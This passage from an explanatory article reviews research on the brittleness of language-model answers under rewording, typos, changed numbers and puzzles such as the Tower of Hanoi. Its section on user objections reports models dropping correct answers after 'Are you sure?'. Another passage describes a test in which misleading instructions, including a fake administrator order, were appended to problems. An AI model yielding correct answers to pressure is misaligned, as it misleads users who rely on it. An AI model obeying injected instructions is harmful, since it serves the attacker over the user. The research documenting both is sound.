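In the Meta tests, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares don't measure how often answers change. For example, a model that always gets 98 questions out of 100 right, and gets the other two right in half of the wordings, would have a total variance of 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099. Wording would contribute 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005, of that, so the model's brittleness score would be 51 percent. That is slightly worse than the score of the model in the table, even though this model is far more dependable.

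The score also includes random variation between runs, because the team ran each wording only once. Suppose the wording had no effect on questions C and D, and the model got each of them right at random half the time. The most likely result of four attempts would still be two right and two wrong, as in the table. The researchers therefore describe the wording component as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

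Each drop in the first table is the worst in its group, so typical losses are smaller. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points to extra spaces but only 3.2 on average over the six ways of corrupting words. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its figures are weak evidence of how it performs with more reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.5, the team compared answers with and without a chain of thought on three kinds of corrupted words. Corruption lowered accuracy from 92.0 to 89.2 percent without a chain of thought, and from 93.0 to 90.6 percent with one. Writing out the reasoning therefore reduced the loss from 2.8 points to 2.4. When GPT-5 graded the chains of thought, it gave slightly lower marks to those written in response to corrupted questions, and higher marks to those that led to correct answers. The researchers infer that reasoning helps mainly when the corruption has not spoiled the reasoning itself.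 But GPT-5 could see the correct answers while grading, which may account for some of the link between high marks and correct answers.

### Wrong answers or rigid scoring?

A scoring program can mark a correct but unusual reply as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to wording arises this way. They ran seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-2-9B, on six tests with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the replies in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and ignores what it writes. In the alternative, Gemini 2.0 Flash receives the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and judges whether the reply matches the answer.

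The scoring method strongly affected how much the results varied with wording. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across the 12 templates under the traditional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini judged the replies, the standard deviation was half a point. Using Gemini as the judge also raised the average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, a conventional program that could recognize equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as Gemini's, so rigid matching caused the instability, rather than automatic scoring in general.

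The same problem probably inflates the largest drop in *Brittlebench*. The Meta team let models reason freely but told them to put the letter of their final answer inside a tag, and the scoring program read only that letter. Llama-3.1-8B scored 21.9 percent with quotation marks around the prompt, and 10.7 percent when the prompt also contained worked examples. Guessing among four options would score about 25 percent, so a model that scores far below that has probably often failed to put a letter inside the tag. This is still a failure for anyone who builds software around the model, but it is not evidence of faulty reasoning.

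Better scoring doesn't remove the whole effect. Hua's team also had people grade answers to 50 questions from each of the six tests, under all 12 templates, using Gemma-2's answers for three of the tests and GPT-4.1-mini's for the others. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either right under every template or wrong under every template, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence of stability. For the other 27 percent, the choice of template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, the graduate-level test, that share was 48 percent. Average accuracy can still stay flat because gains on some questions cancel losses on others, as they do for questions C and D in the example. A developer choosing between models can reasonably rely on the average, but the cancellation doesn't help a user with a single question.

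A language model used as a judge may also be sensitive to wording, which *JudgeSense* (2026) examines. In a small test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini chose the better of two responses under two equivalent sets of instructions. GPT-4o-mini's majority preference stayed the same for 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's for 7. However, comparing a reply with a known answer is easier than choosing between two responses, and the judge in the study by Hua and colleagues agreed closely with people when making that comparison.

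### Changing a name or writing out a number

School mathematics problems are simpler to score because each has a single numerical answer. In *Fragile Reasoning* (April 2026), Han, Rizk and Santosh tested models on 677 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection. They replaced the characters' names in 341 problems and rewrote numbers in an equivalent format, such as "5 dollars" for "$5", in the other 336. They counted an answer flip whenever a model got the original right and the altered version wrong. All the models used greedy decoding, which involves no random choice of tokens.

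| Model | All problems | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

The highest of these rates is hard to reconcile with other measurements. By the study's definition, a model can flip only on a problem it solved in its original form, so to flip on 63.1 percent of the number problems, Mistral-7B must have solved at least that many. Yet Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that a slightly newer version of Mistral-7B solved only 39.7 percent of GSM8K problems. The selection of problems or the prompt may explain the difference, or the count may include changes from one wrong answer to another. Han and colleagues do not report the models' accuracy on the original problems, which would settle the question. They also do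 not count flips from wrong to right, so their figures cannot show how much the changes lowered the models' overall scores.

The study also examined where in the network the two versions of a problem part ways. Each layer of a language model passes on a list of numbers, the hidden state, to the next. A method called the logit lens takes the hidden state h at layer l and treats it as if it came from the last layer:

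p(l) = softmax(W·h(l))

W is the table of weights that normally converts the final hidden state into token scores. Applying it at each layer gives a provisional guess at the next token. The researchers looked for the first layer at which the guesses for the original and the altered problem differed. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, this happened at layer 9.1 on average when the answer flipped and at 11.6 when it did not. The averages were 13.0 and 14.7 in Llama-3-8B, and 17.2 and 19.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. The two groups overlap heavily, so early divergence poorly predicts whether a particular answer will flip. What happens after the divergence is more informative, because the network damps the disturbance in some cases and amplifies it in others. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the two sets of guesses was about 1.7 times as large for flipped answers as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times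 as large at the last layer.

To test whether a flip began at a single point in the model, the researchers reran altered problems and replaced the hidden states at the differing tokens with those from the original problem, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 cases for Llama-3-8B, but in only 3 of 60 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. The three models are similar in size and make the same kind of mistake, but they make it in different ways internally, so a repair that works for one may do nothing for another. Even in Llama-3-8B, the best repair fixed only 12 percent of the flips.

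### Typing errors and the numbers they hit

A language model processes text as tokens rather than letters, which helps explain why a typo can do more harm than a full paraphrase. A common word is often a single token, but "expkains" breaks into several unfamiliar pieces. Zhu and colleagues compared typos with filler words like "um", which lengthen the prompt without breaking up words. Qwen3.5-9B solved 84.5 percent of the unaltered GSM8K problems and 84.0 percent with fillers. Its accuracy fell to 70.6 percent when the researchers replaced one letter with its neighbor on the keyboard in 10 percent of the words, and to 56.9 percent when they swapped two adjacent characters instead. Broken words don't fully explain the harm, since errors typical of scanners broke up words even more but lowered the accuracy of the larger Llama-3.3-70B by only a few points.

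Some of these typing errors changed the question itself. If a swap turns 48 into 84, the problem has a different correct answer, and a model that solves it correctly gets marked wrong. Across four small models, 77 percent of correct answers became wrong when a swap affected a number, compared with 33 percent when it affected only words. The 77 percent figure therefore doesn't measure brittleness, but 33 percent is still high for typing errors that left the numbers intact.

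Golsefid's experiment avoided this problem because its program rejected any altered question in which a number had changed. It used the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, an earlier test of mathematical reasoning, and an accuracy score that gives more weight to heavily altered questions. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 98.0 percent on the originals and 98.9 percent on misspelled versions, while Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 94.3 to 93.5 percent. Paraphrases and layout changes made little difference to either model. The small model phi4-mini fell from 72.3 to 47.2 percent on the misspelled versions. So on easy problems, the stronger models of 2025 had largely overcome this kind of brittleness.

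### Does more reasoning help?

GPT-5.4, a 2026 model from OpenAI, lets developers choose how much it reasons before it answers. Zhu and colleagues tested it with reasoning switched off and at high effort, using 100 questions from each of four tests. Without typing errors, it scored 90.8 percent with reasoning off and 90.5 percent at high effort. With keyboard errors in 10 percent of the words, those scores fell to 81.5 and 75.8 percent. The researchers suspect that a long chain of thought carries an early misreading forward instead of correcting it. Corrupted numbers cannot fully explain the drops, since one of the largest, from 86 to 63 percent, was on a test about how everyday scenes continue. But the samples are small, and on questions about physical common sense the score fell less at high effort than with reasoning off, so the claim that reasoning makes typing errors more harmful needs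 a larger test.

Reasoning helped a great deal on logic problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what, each in two equivalent versions. At medium and high effort, the model was almost perfectly accurate and consistent on chains of up to 1,024 links, while at low effort its consistency fell to 78 percent at 1,024. At 2,048 links, the model at high effort still got 94 percent of the original versions right but only 65 percent of the equivalent ones, though it had not run out of room to write. Extra reasoning seems to have increased the length at which wording starts to matter without eliminating the effect, although few people will ask a question with 2,048 links. These results don't cover GPT-5.5 and its successors, the models whose reasoning Bubeck defends.

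On competition mathematics, surface changes may matter less than a model's failure to detect that a problem has become impossible. The organizers of a 2026 contest altered olympiad problems that models could solve and recorded which alterations made accuracy fall sharply. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) analyzed a sample of seven problems across eight systems. Adding a contradiction made accuracy fall sharply in 43 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent or less for surface changes. Seven problems are too few for a firm estimate, but a separate test gave a consistent result. When Ishraq and colleagues inserted a contradiction into competition problems, the small reasoning model Skywork-OR1-Math-7B did not flag it in any of 274 attempts, and in 44 percent of them it gave the answer to the original problem. Golsefid found something similar with stronger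 models. When a school problem rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it only 7 to 8 percent of the time and otherwise mostly calculated a number. These failures are the opposite of answer flips, because the answer stays the same even though the question has changed and no longer supports it.

### When the user objects

An answer can also change because the user doubts it. In *Comparing ChatGPT and GPT-4 performance in USMLE soft skill assessments* (2023), researchers asked both models 80 questions on the interpersonal side of medicine and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" GPT-4 kept all of its answers, including the eight wrong ones. ChatGPT changed 66, including 40 of its 50 correct answers. It also changed 26 of its 30 wrong answers but corrected only 14 of them, so its number of correct answers fell from 50 to 24.

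A model can reasonably change its answer after an objection, since the user may well be right, but it should change wrong answers more often than right ones. ChatGPT changed 87 percent of its wrong answers and 80 percent of its right ones, so the question made it switch almost regardless of whether it had been correct.

Later models were steadier, but they still changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study based on the Chinese licensing exam for nurses, challenged four systems' answers to 237 questions over three rounds. Gemini 2.0 Pro changed 43 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 10 wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. GPT-4o lost 41 correct answers and corrected 18 wrong ones, while DeepSeek V3 lost 38 and corrected 17. Sider Fusion had the smallest net loss, with 27 lost and 25 corrected,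 but also the lowest final score.

Adding misleading instructions to a question can also change the answer. Golsefid left school problems intact but appended instructions ranging from a mild suggestion to use the wrong operation to a fake order from an administrator. The weighted accuracy of o4-mini fell from 98.0 to 87.1 percent and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 94.3 to 74.0 percent, although typing errors had barely affected either model. Both models could evidently do the arithmetic. Developers train models to follow instructions, but these two lacked a reliable way to tell which ones to ignore.

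Repeating a false statement over a longer conversation can also change a model's answer. In a press release, *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026), University of Arizona News describes an experiment that tested this on seven models. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least, and all seven did worse on obscure topics. Some models accepted a false statement, rejected it and then accepted it again, so the answer a user got depended on when the conversation stopped. DeepSeek-R1 was rated the easiest to persuade, but mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that the researchers could not interpret reliably. It was also the newest of the seven and dates from January 2025, so the experiment does not show how the models of late 2026 would respond.

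## Do models follow a procedure or match familiar problems?

Besides adding typing errors or changing the layout, which leave a problem the same, a tester can change the problem itself but keep the method that solves it. A person who has learned long division can divide numbers they have never seen before, and longer numbers only take more time. If they had only memorized worked examples, they would do well on those and on close copies, but worse the less a problem resembled them. Marcus's small networks failed the simplest form of this test. They learned to copy even numbers but then failed on every odd one.

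Accuracy can fall on larger problems even if a model follows a procedure, because it may make occasional mistakes, as people do. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.999, that is 97 percent for 31 steps, 77 percent for 255, 36 percent for 1,023 and less than 2 percent for 4,095. A model that solves a long, familiar problem but fails a short, unfamiliar one would be better evidence of matching than falling accuracy is.

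### New numbers in old problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) applied the test to school mathematics. The researchers turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates, replacing the names and numbers with variables and adding conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring whole numbers of people. They generated 50 variants of each question and gave all 5,000 to 25 models. Most were open models with 2 to 27 billion weights, but the team also tested GPT-4o and the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview.

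Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original 100 questions than they typically did on the 50 sets of variants, though the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. Changing the names in a question affected scores less than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested that some original questions had leaked into the training data, and hypothesized that the models were trying to reproduce steps from their training rather than reasoning logically.

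Scores also varied between the sets of variants. Gemma2-9B did more than 12 points better on its best set than on its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the gap was about 15 points. Chance can produce gaps this large. If a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions will typically be about 4 points away from 80, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will be about 18 points apart. Still, the spread shows that the models solved some questions with one set of numbers and missed them with another, which would never happen if they followed a flawless procedure.

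Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the questions longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. A harder version lowered the price again after 25 minutes, and a third added a discount on large bills. Accuracy fell with each addition, and by more each time. But the longer questions need more steps, so this result is equally consistent with models matching familiar problems and with models following a procedure but sometimes making mistakes.

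A separate test added relevant-sounding remarks that did not change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65 percent for Phi-3-mini and substantially for o1-preview. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, without the remark, mostly did not help. The models seemed to turn phrases into operations, treating "discount" as a signal to multiply regardless of context.

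This is stronger evidence of matching than the changed numbers, because the correct calculation stays the same length. It isn't conclusive, since a reader may reasonably assume a school question mentions small kiwis for a reason, though nothing in the question suggests that they don't count.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main experiment with 20 of the open models, all of them below 30 billion weights. They objected that the Apple team had compared average scores without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. Some questions are harder than others, and the 50 variants of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. They therefore fitted this equation for each model:

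log[P / (1 − P)] = a + b·v + u

P is the probability of a correct answer, v is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template, which the original shares with its variants. If b is clearly below zero, the model does worse on variants. To estimate how much b could vary by chance, the researchers refitted the equation on 2,000 random resamplings of the templates.

Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. That count does not correct for having run 20 tests, about one of which would be significant by chance. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple team had reported no significant increase in their range. When Długosz and colleagues added number size to the equation, the effect lost its significance in four of those eight models.

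The eight models also seemed to fail for different reasons. The drop disappeared for phi-2 when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, which suggests that the model had trouble with calculation. The drop disappeared for gemma-2b when the worked examples listed the given quantities under a separate heading, so this model may have lost track of what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only two models for which the researchers found no explanation other than learned patterns.

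A set of 100 templates is too small to detect a small drop reliably, so a statistically non-significant result does not prove that nothing changed. The original study's consistent drop across most models still needs explaining. But all the models answered the same questions, so anything that made the variants harder, such as larger numbers, would have lowered most of their scores together. The re-evaluation greatly weakens the claim that changed numbers expose a general lack of reasoning. It did not test questions with irrelevant remarks or any of OpenAI's models, so it does not overturn the kiwi result, which remains a finding about the models of 2024.

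### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 another Apple team, with some of the same members, turned to puzzles whose size they could adjust. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution is a short recursive procedure: move all the disks but the largest to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, then move the others on top of it the same way. If n disks take T(n) moves, then T(n) = 2·T(n − 1) + 1, which works out to 2ⁿ − 1. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

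*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on this puzzle and three others, with 25 attempts at each size and a simulator to check every move. For Claude and DeepSeek, it also tested versions that answer without a long chain of thought. These versions matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles but did worse on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero. As puzzles approached the size where this happened, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit.

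When the researchers put the full solution method in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved the five-disk tower almost every time but failed a version of River Crossing that takes only 11 moves. In that puzzle, three actors and their agents cross a river in a boat for two, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Claude typically went wrong around the fourth crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains fewer examples of River Crossing at this size, though they did not examine the training data.

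Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus. Lawsen correctly objected that the Apple team had marked models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. Lawsen also objected that output limits rule out long solutions. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks in Tower of Hanoi. But Lawsen acknowledged that most models collapsed before nine disks, so the limit could not be the cause. Lawsen argued instead that the models cut their answers short, and cited a transcript in which one stopped "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small.

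In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. They kept their main conclusion because the errors came well before any limit. The first illegal or mistaken move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. Stopping early to save space would not explain these wrong moves. Switching off random sampling did not help DeepSeek-R1, which then failed at eight disks, whereas it solved 18 percent of those puzzles with sampling.

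A steady rate of slips doesn't explain these numbers either. Suppose "almost every time" means that Claude solved the five-disk tower in 95 percent of attempts. At the same rate of slips per move, it would solve eight disks about 66 percent of the time, but its accuracy there was close to zero. Slips per move must therefore have become more common as the tower grew. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) still attributes the collapse to an accumulation of small random errors. In that experiment, the tower always had ten disks, and models had to give only the first part of the solution, up to a number of moves that varied. The labels were shuffled to rule out memorized solutions. As the number of moves increased, accuracy fell along the curve that the error model predicted. This good fit doesn't exclude other causes, but a model could well have the right procedure and lose its place more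 easily as the text it must keep track of gets longer.

Two experiments suggest that output length is not the main reason models fail at the Tower of Hanoi. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns struggled from four disks on, mostly because they moved disks back and forth without breaking any rule. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time in a program that kept track of the disks and blocked illegal moves. Both models collapsed at smaller sizes than when they wrote out the whole solution at once,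 and they often went round in loops. This result also counts against difficulty in remembering where the disks are as the main cause. The researchers ran each case only once, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

The results for River Crossing were different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the small puzzles with a boat for two, including the size that Apple's models had failed, and reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. The 100-pair task is long but easy. Two pairs row over, one pair rows back, and this repeats for 197 crossings without separating anyone from their agent. The model had most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, which allows very few solutions and no such simple routine. So a 2025 model could repeat a simple routine for about 200 steps, which memorized examples alone would hardly explain, but it could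 not sustain the tower puzzle's more intricate routine.

Writing a correct program for one of these puzzles is limited evidence of reasoning, because standard programs probably occur in the training data, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, and a model could write one from memory. Their deeper disagreement with Lawsen is about what counts as reasoning. Lawsen considers writing out hundreds of moves to be typing. Shojaee and colleagues compare it to an exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher wants to know whether they can carry out the steps, even though software could supply the answer. A user who only needs the puzzle solved can accept Lawsen's view, but the steps matter to someone who wants to rely on a long chain of thought with no program to check it.

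Evidence on later models is thinner. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still solved the Tower of Hanoi at the fourth level. GPT-5 Pro failed there but solved logic problems up to the sixth level, while most of the other models failed them from the third level on. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube. This uneven pattern suggests that the models have skills tied to particular puzzles more than one general ability to follow rules.

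The researchers also treat a sudden collapse as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually. That doesn't follow for the Tower of Hanoi, where each added disk doubles the number of moves. Even if a model followed the right procedure and made only one mistake per thousand moves, its accuracy would fall from 77 percent at eight disks to under 2 percent at twelve. The researchers define the collapse point as where accuracy falls most steeply, but every falling curve has such a point. They also list sizes for closed models whose companies have never published them, which is a reason to doubt the rest.

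GPT-5.4 followed chains of 1,024 logical links with near-perfect accuracy, which is about as many steps as a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi needs. The limits seen in 2025 were therefore not fixed limits on the length of reasoning. The newest models may still be unable to solve the tower by hand, because that requires keeping track of more than following a chain does.

### Logic problems that a tester can tune

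Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi makes the problem both longer and harder, so the puzzle can't separate the effects of length and difficulty. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) uses problems in which the two can be varied separately. Each problem is a list of statements of the form "A or B", and the question is whether all of them can be true at once. Logicians call this 2-SAT, and a simple procedure always solves it.

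The procedure rests on the fact that "A or B" means "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A". Suppose that everyone must join either the blue team or the red team, and that four statements hold:

- Ann is on red or Bob is on blue.
- Bob is on red or Ann is on red.
- Ann is on blue or Carl is on blue.
- Carl is on red or Ann is on blue.

If Ann is on blue, Bob is on blue, so Ann is on red. But if Ann is on red, Carl is on blue, so Ann is on blue. Either choice leads to its opposite, so no arrangement works. A list of statements is contradictory exactly when some claim leads to its opposite and back again, so a solver only has to follow the implications.

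Es-sebbani and colleagues gave such problems to seven open models with 14 to 120 billion weights. On contradictory lists of about five statements, Qwen3-Next-80B was right every time and GPT-OSS-120B was right 92 percent of the time. With about 100 statements, they scored 77 and 40 percent, and Phi-4-reasoning fell from 83 percent to zero. The researchers counted answers that reached the length limit as wrong, which lowered the scores of Phi-4-reasoning-plus in particular because it writes long answers.

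When a solution existed, the models also had to produce one. On one family of problems with about 50 statements, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered that a solution existed in every case, but gave a valid one in only 8 percent. A yes-or-no test would have counted all of these answers as correct. Llama-3.3-70B answered "yes" to 88 percent of the contradictory lists, so its high score on solvable lists is little evidence that it could tell the two apart.

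Some of the failures suggest that the models use a specific shortcut. In one family of problems, one group of statements is easiest to satisfy by making things true, another group by making things false, and a single statement links the two. The models did best when one group was much larger than the other and worst when the groups were equal, even though the problems with equal groups were not longer. This is what one would expect if a model set everything to true or everything to false, depending on which fits most of the statements. That shortcut works when one group is much larger but gives no guidance when the groups are equal.

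Changes that left the logic intact also affected accuracy. Shuffling the statements significantly changed accuracy in every family, raising it in one and lowering it in the rest. Adding unrelated statements lowered accuracy in most families. When the researchers appended a copy of a 50-statement list with new names, the result was about as hard for the models as 100 different statements, and their chains of thought rarely mentioned the repetition. Moving the problem from teams to door locks or party guests made little difference, as long as each statement kept a fixed form. But when a language model rewrote the statements as short detective, spy or heist stories, accuracy dropped by about 25 points.

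These results suggest that the models have pieces of a method and use different ones depending on how the problem looks. They could hardly solve new lists with dozens of statements just by recalling examples, and many chains of thought correctly simplified the problem. But if the models reliably followed the arrows, the balance between true and false would not affect them. All seven are open models, smaller than the leading commercial ones, so we can infer little from the figures about how well the best systems of late 2026 would do.

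### Shortcuts and familiar text

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) explains this kind of failure in general terms. It defines a shortcut as a rule that works on standard tests but fails under harder or different conditions. A network that has mostly seen cows in meadows may learn to look for grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. Training reinforces any rule that predicts the right labels in the training data, and the easiest one to learn may not be the one people intended. Subtracting whatever number follows "but" would similarly solve many school problems. Ordinary test questions resemble the training data, so the shortcut works on them too. It is exposed only by a question where the shortcut and the proper method give different answers, such as the kiwi problem.

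Language models are first trained to predict likely text, which is another reason they might favor the familiar. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Tom McCoy and colleagues predicted that this training would affect accuracy even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested this with a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so decoding takes the same steps whatever the message. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. The same group later found that the reasoning model o1 did much better overall but still did better on likely text than on unlikely text.

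A preference for likely text is useful when a model is unsure of a letter, because the word that usually fits is a good guess. It also helps the model read past typing errors. But a cipher can encode an improbable sentence, and the preference then leads the model to replace it with a more likely one. Such an answer is arbitrary by the definition used for the loan decisions, since how often a phrase appears on the web has no bearing on what a particular cipher encodes.

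Other studies connect accuracy with the training data more directly. Mirzadeh and colleagues cite two of them. In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that models did better on test items whose terms occurred more often in the training data. Nouha Dziri and colleagues broke multi-step problems down into partial calculations and found that the whole chain of calculations had appeared in training much more often for correct answers than for wrong ones. Frequent items may also be easier, which could explain such correlations. The cipher experiment is more convincing on this point because the steps stay the same.

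### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Behavior alone can't show what a network computes, so some researchers have looked inside. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied arithmetic in Llama-3-8B and a few other open models. They located the small part of the network that accounts for most of its answers to simple sums, then examined when the individual units in that part became active. Many responded to a simple numerical pattern, such as a result within a certain range or a number with a certain last digit, and slightly raised the scores of answers that fit it. No single unit did the sum, but their combined effect usually gave the right answer the highest score. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a general algorithm or a memorized table.

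Such rules can work well together. Suppose a network has to add 347 and 286. One set of rules estimates the total at about 630, with an error of no more than 4, and another determines that the last digit is 3. Only 633 ends in 3 among the numbers from 626 to 634, so the network gives the exact answer, although neither set of rules could find it alone. This works for any pair of numbers, even one the network has never seen, as long as the estimate is close enough.

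If the estimate becomes less accurate as the numbers grow, accuracy still stays at 100 percent while the error is below 5, because the nearest number with the right last digit is the correct sum. But if the correct sum is 633 and the estimate is 627, off by 6, the nearest number ending in 3 is 623, and the answer is wrong by ten. The estimate worsens gradually, but the answers change suddenly from perfect to wrong, so a tester who tried only smaller numbers would have no warning.

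Thousands of partial rules, each covering a different range or kind of problem, may overlap so widely that almost every ordinary question is covered. But an unusual question may have no rule that applies, or two rules that support different answers. This would explain why a model can be right about problems that are new to it and then fail on one that a person finds no harder. It also makes Kambhampati's phrase "approximate retrieval" a little clearer, since a network can combine fragments of method without storing whole solutions. When asked how it did the sum, though, a model may describe the school method of carrying the one instead of these partial rules.

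### Can a network learn a general algorithm?

Networks can learn a procedure, at least on a small scale. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer with one layer, where language models have dozens. Its task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The network trained on about a third of the possible pairs. At first it memorized them and failed on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

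The researchers worked out what the network had learned. It turned each number into an angle, as if placing it on a circle, and combined the two angles using standard formulas from trigonometry. Each possible answer c then received a score built from terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is a whole number that sets how many times the angle goes round the circle. The cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a full turn, which happens exactly when c is the correct remainder. With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network used several values and added the results. Only the right answer is at the peak of every wave.

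This is a real algorithm, and it works for every pair, including pairs absent from training. But it cannot represent 113 or any larger number, so the network would fail a test that used them. A network can therefore fail outside its training range even if it uses a general method within that range.

Full-sized language models may contain something similar. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent numbers along a helix and appear to add by rotating it. The helix combines several circles with a straight line that tracks size. Nikankin's group had studied models from the same families and described a collection of separate rules. The two accounts may partly describe the same machinery, because a unit that responds to a number's last digit is also responding to its position on a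 circle with ten places. If so, how general the method is depends on how exactly the pieces fit together and over what range of numbers.

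## Why can the same question get different answers on different runs?

DeepSeek-R1 solved the same eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle in 18 percent of its attempts. The most obvious cause of this variation is that most systems choose tokens at random. But rounding errors in the arithmetic and the other requests a server is handling can also change an answer, even with random choice switched off.

### Random draws

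Random sampling makes two runs diverge quickly. In the earlier example with four possible words after "So long and thanks for", the chance that two runs pick the same word is 0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08², or about a third. In the other two thirds of cases, the runs pick different words and continue from different texts.

The program does not need real chance for this. A pseudo-random number generator calculates a sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, express this as

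Y = D(P, R)

where Y is the text, P stands for the token probabilities, D is the procedure that picks tokens, and R is the state of the generator. If all the inputs are the same, the text is the same too, so a system that samples can still be repeatable.

At a temperature of zero, which in practice means greedy decoding, the generator isn't used, so the text depends only on P. But P itself varies slightly, so a model at temperature zero often gives different answers to the same question, though many researchers have assumed that it always gives the same one. According to *CoRun* (2026), the same prompt can produce different texts even when users fix both the sampling settings and the seed.

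### Rounding and other people's requests

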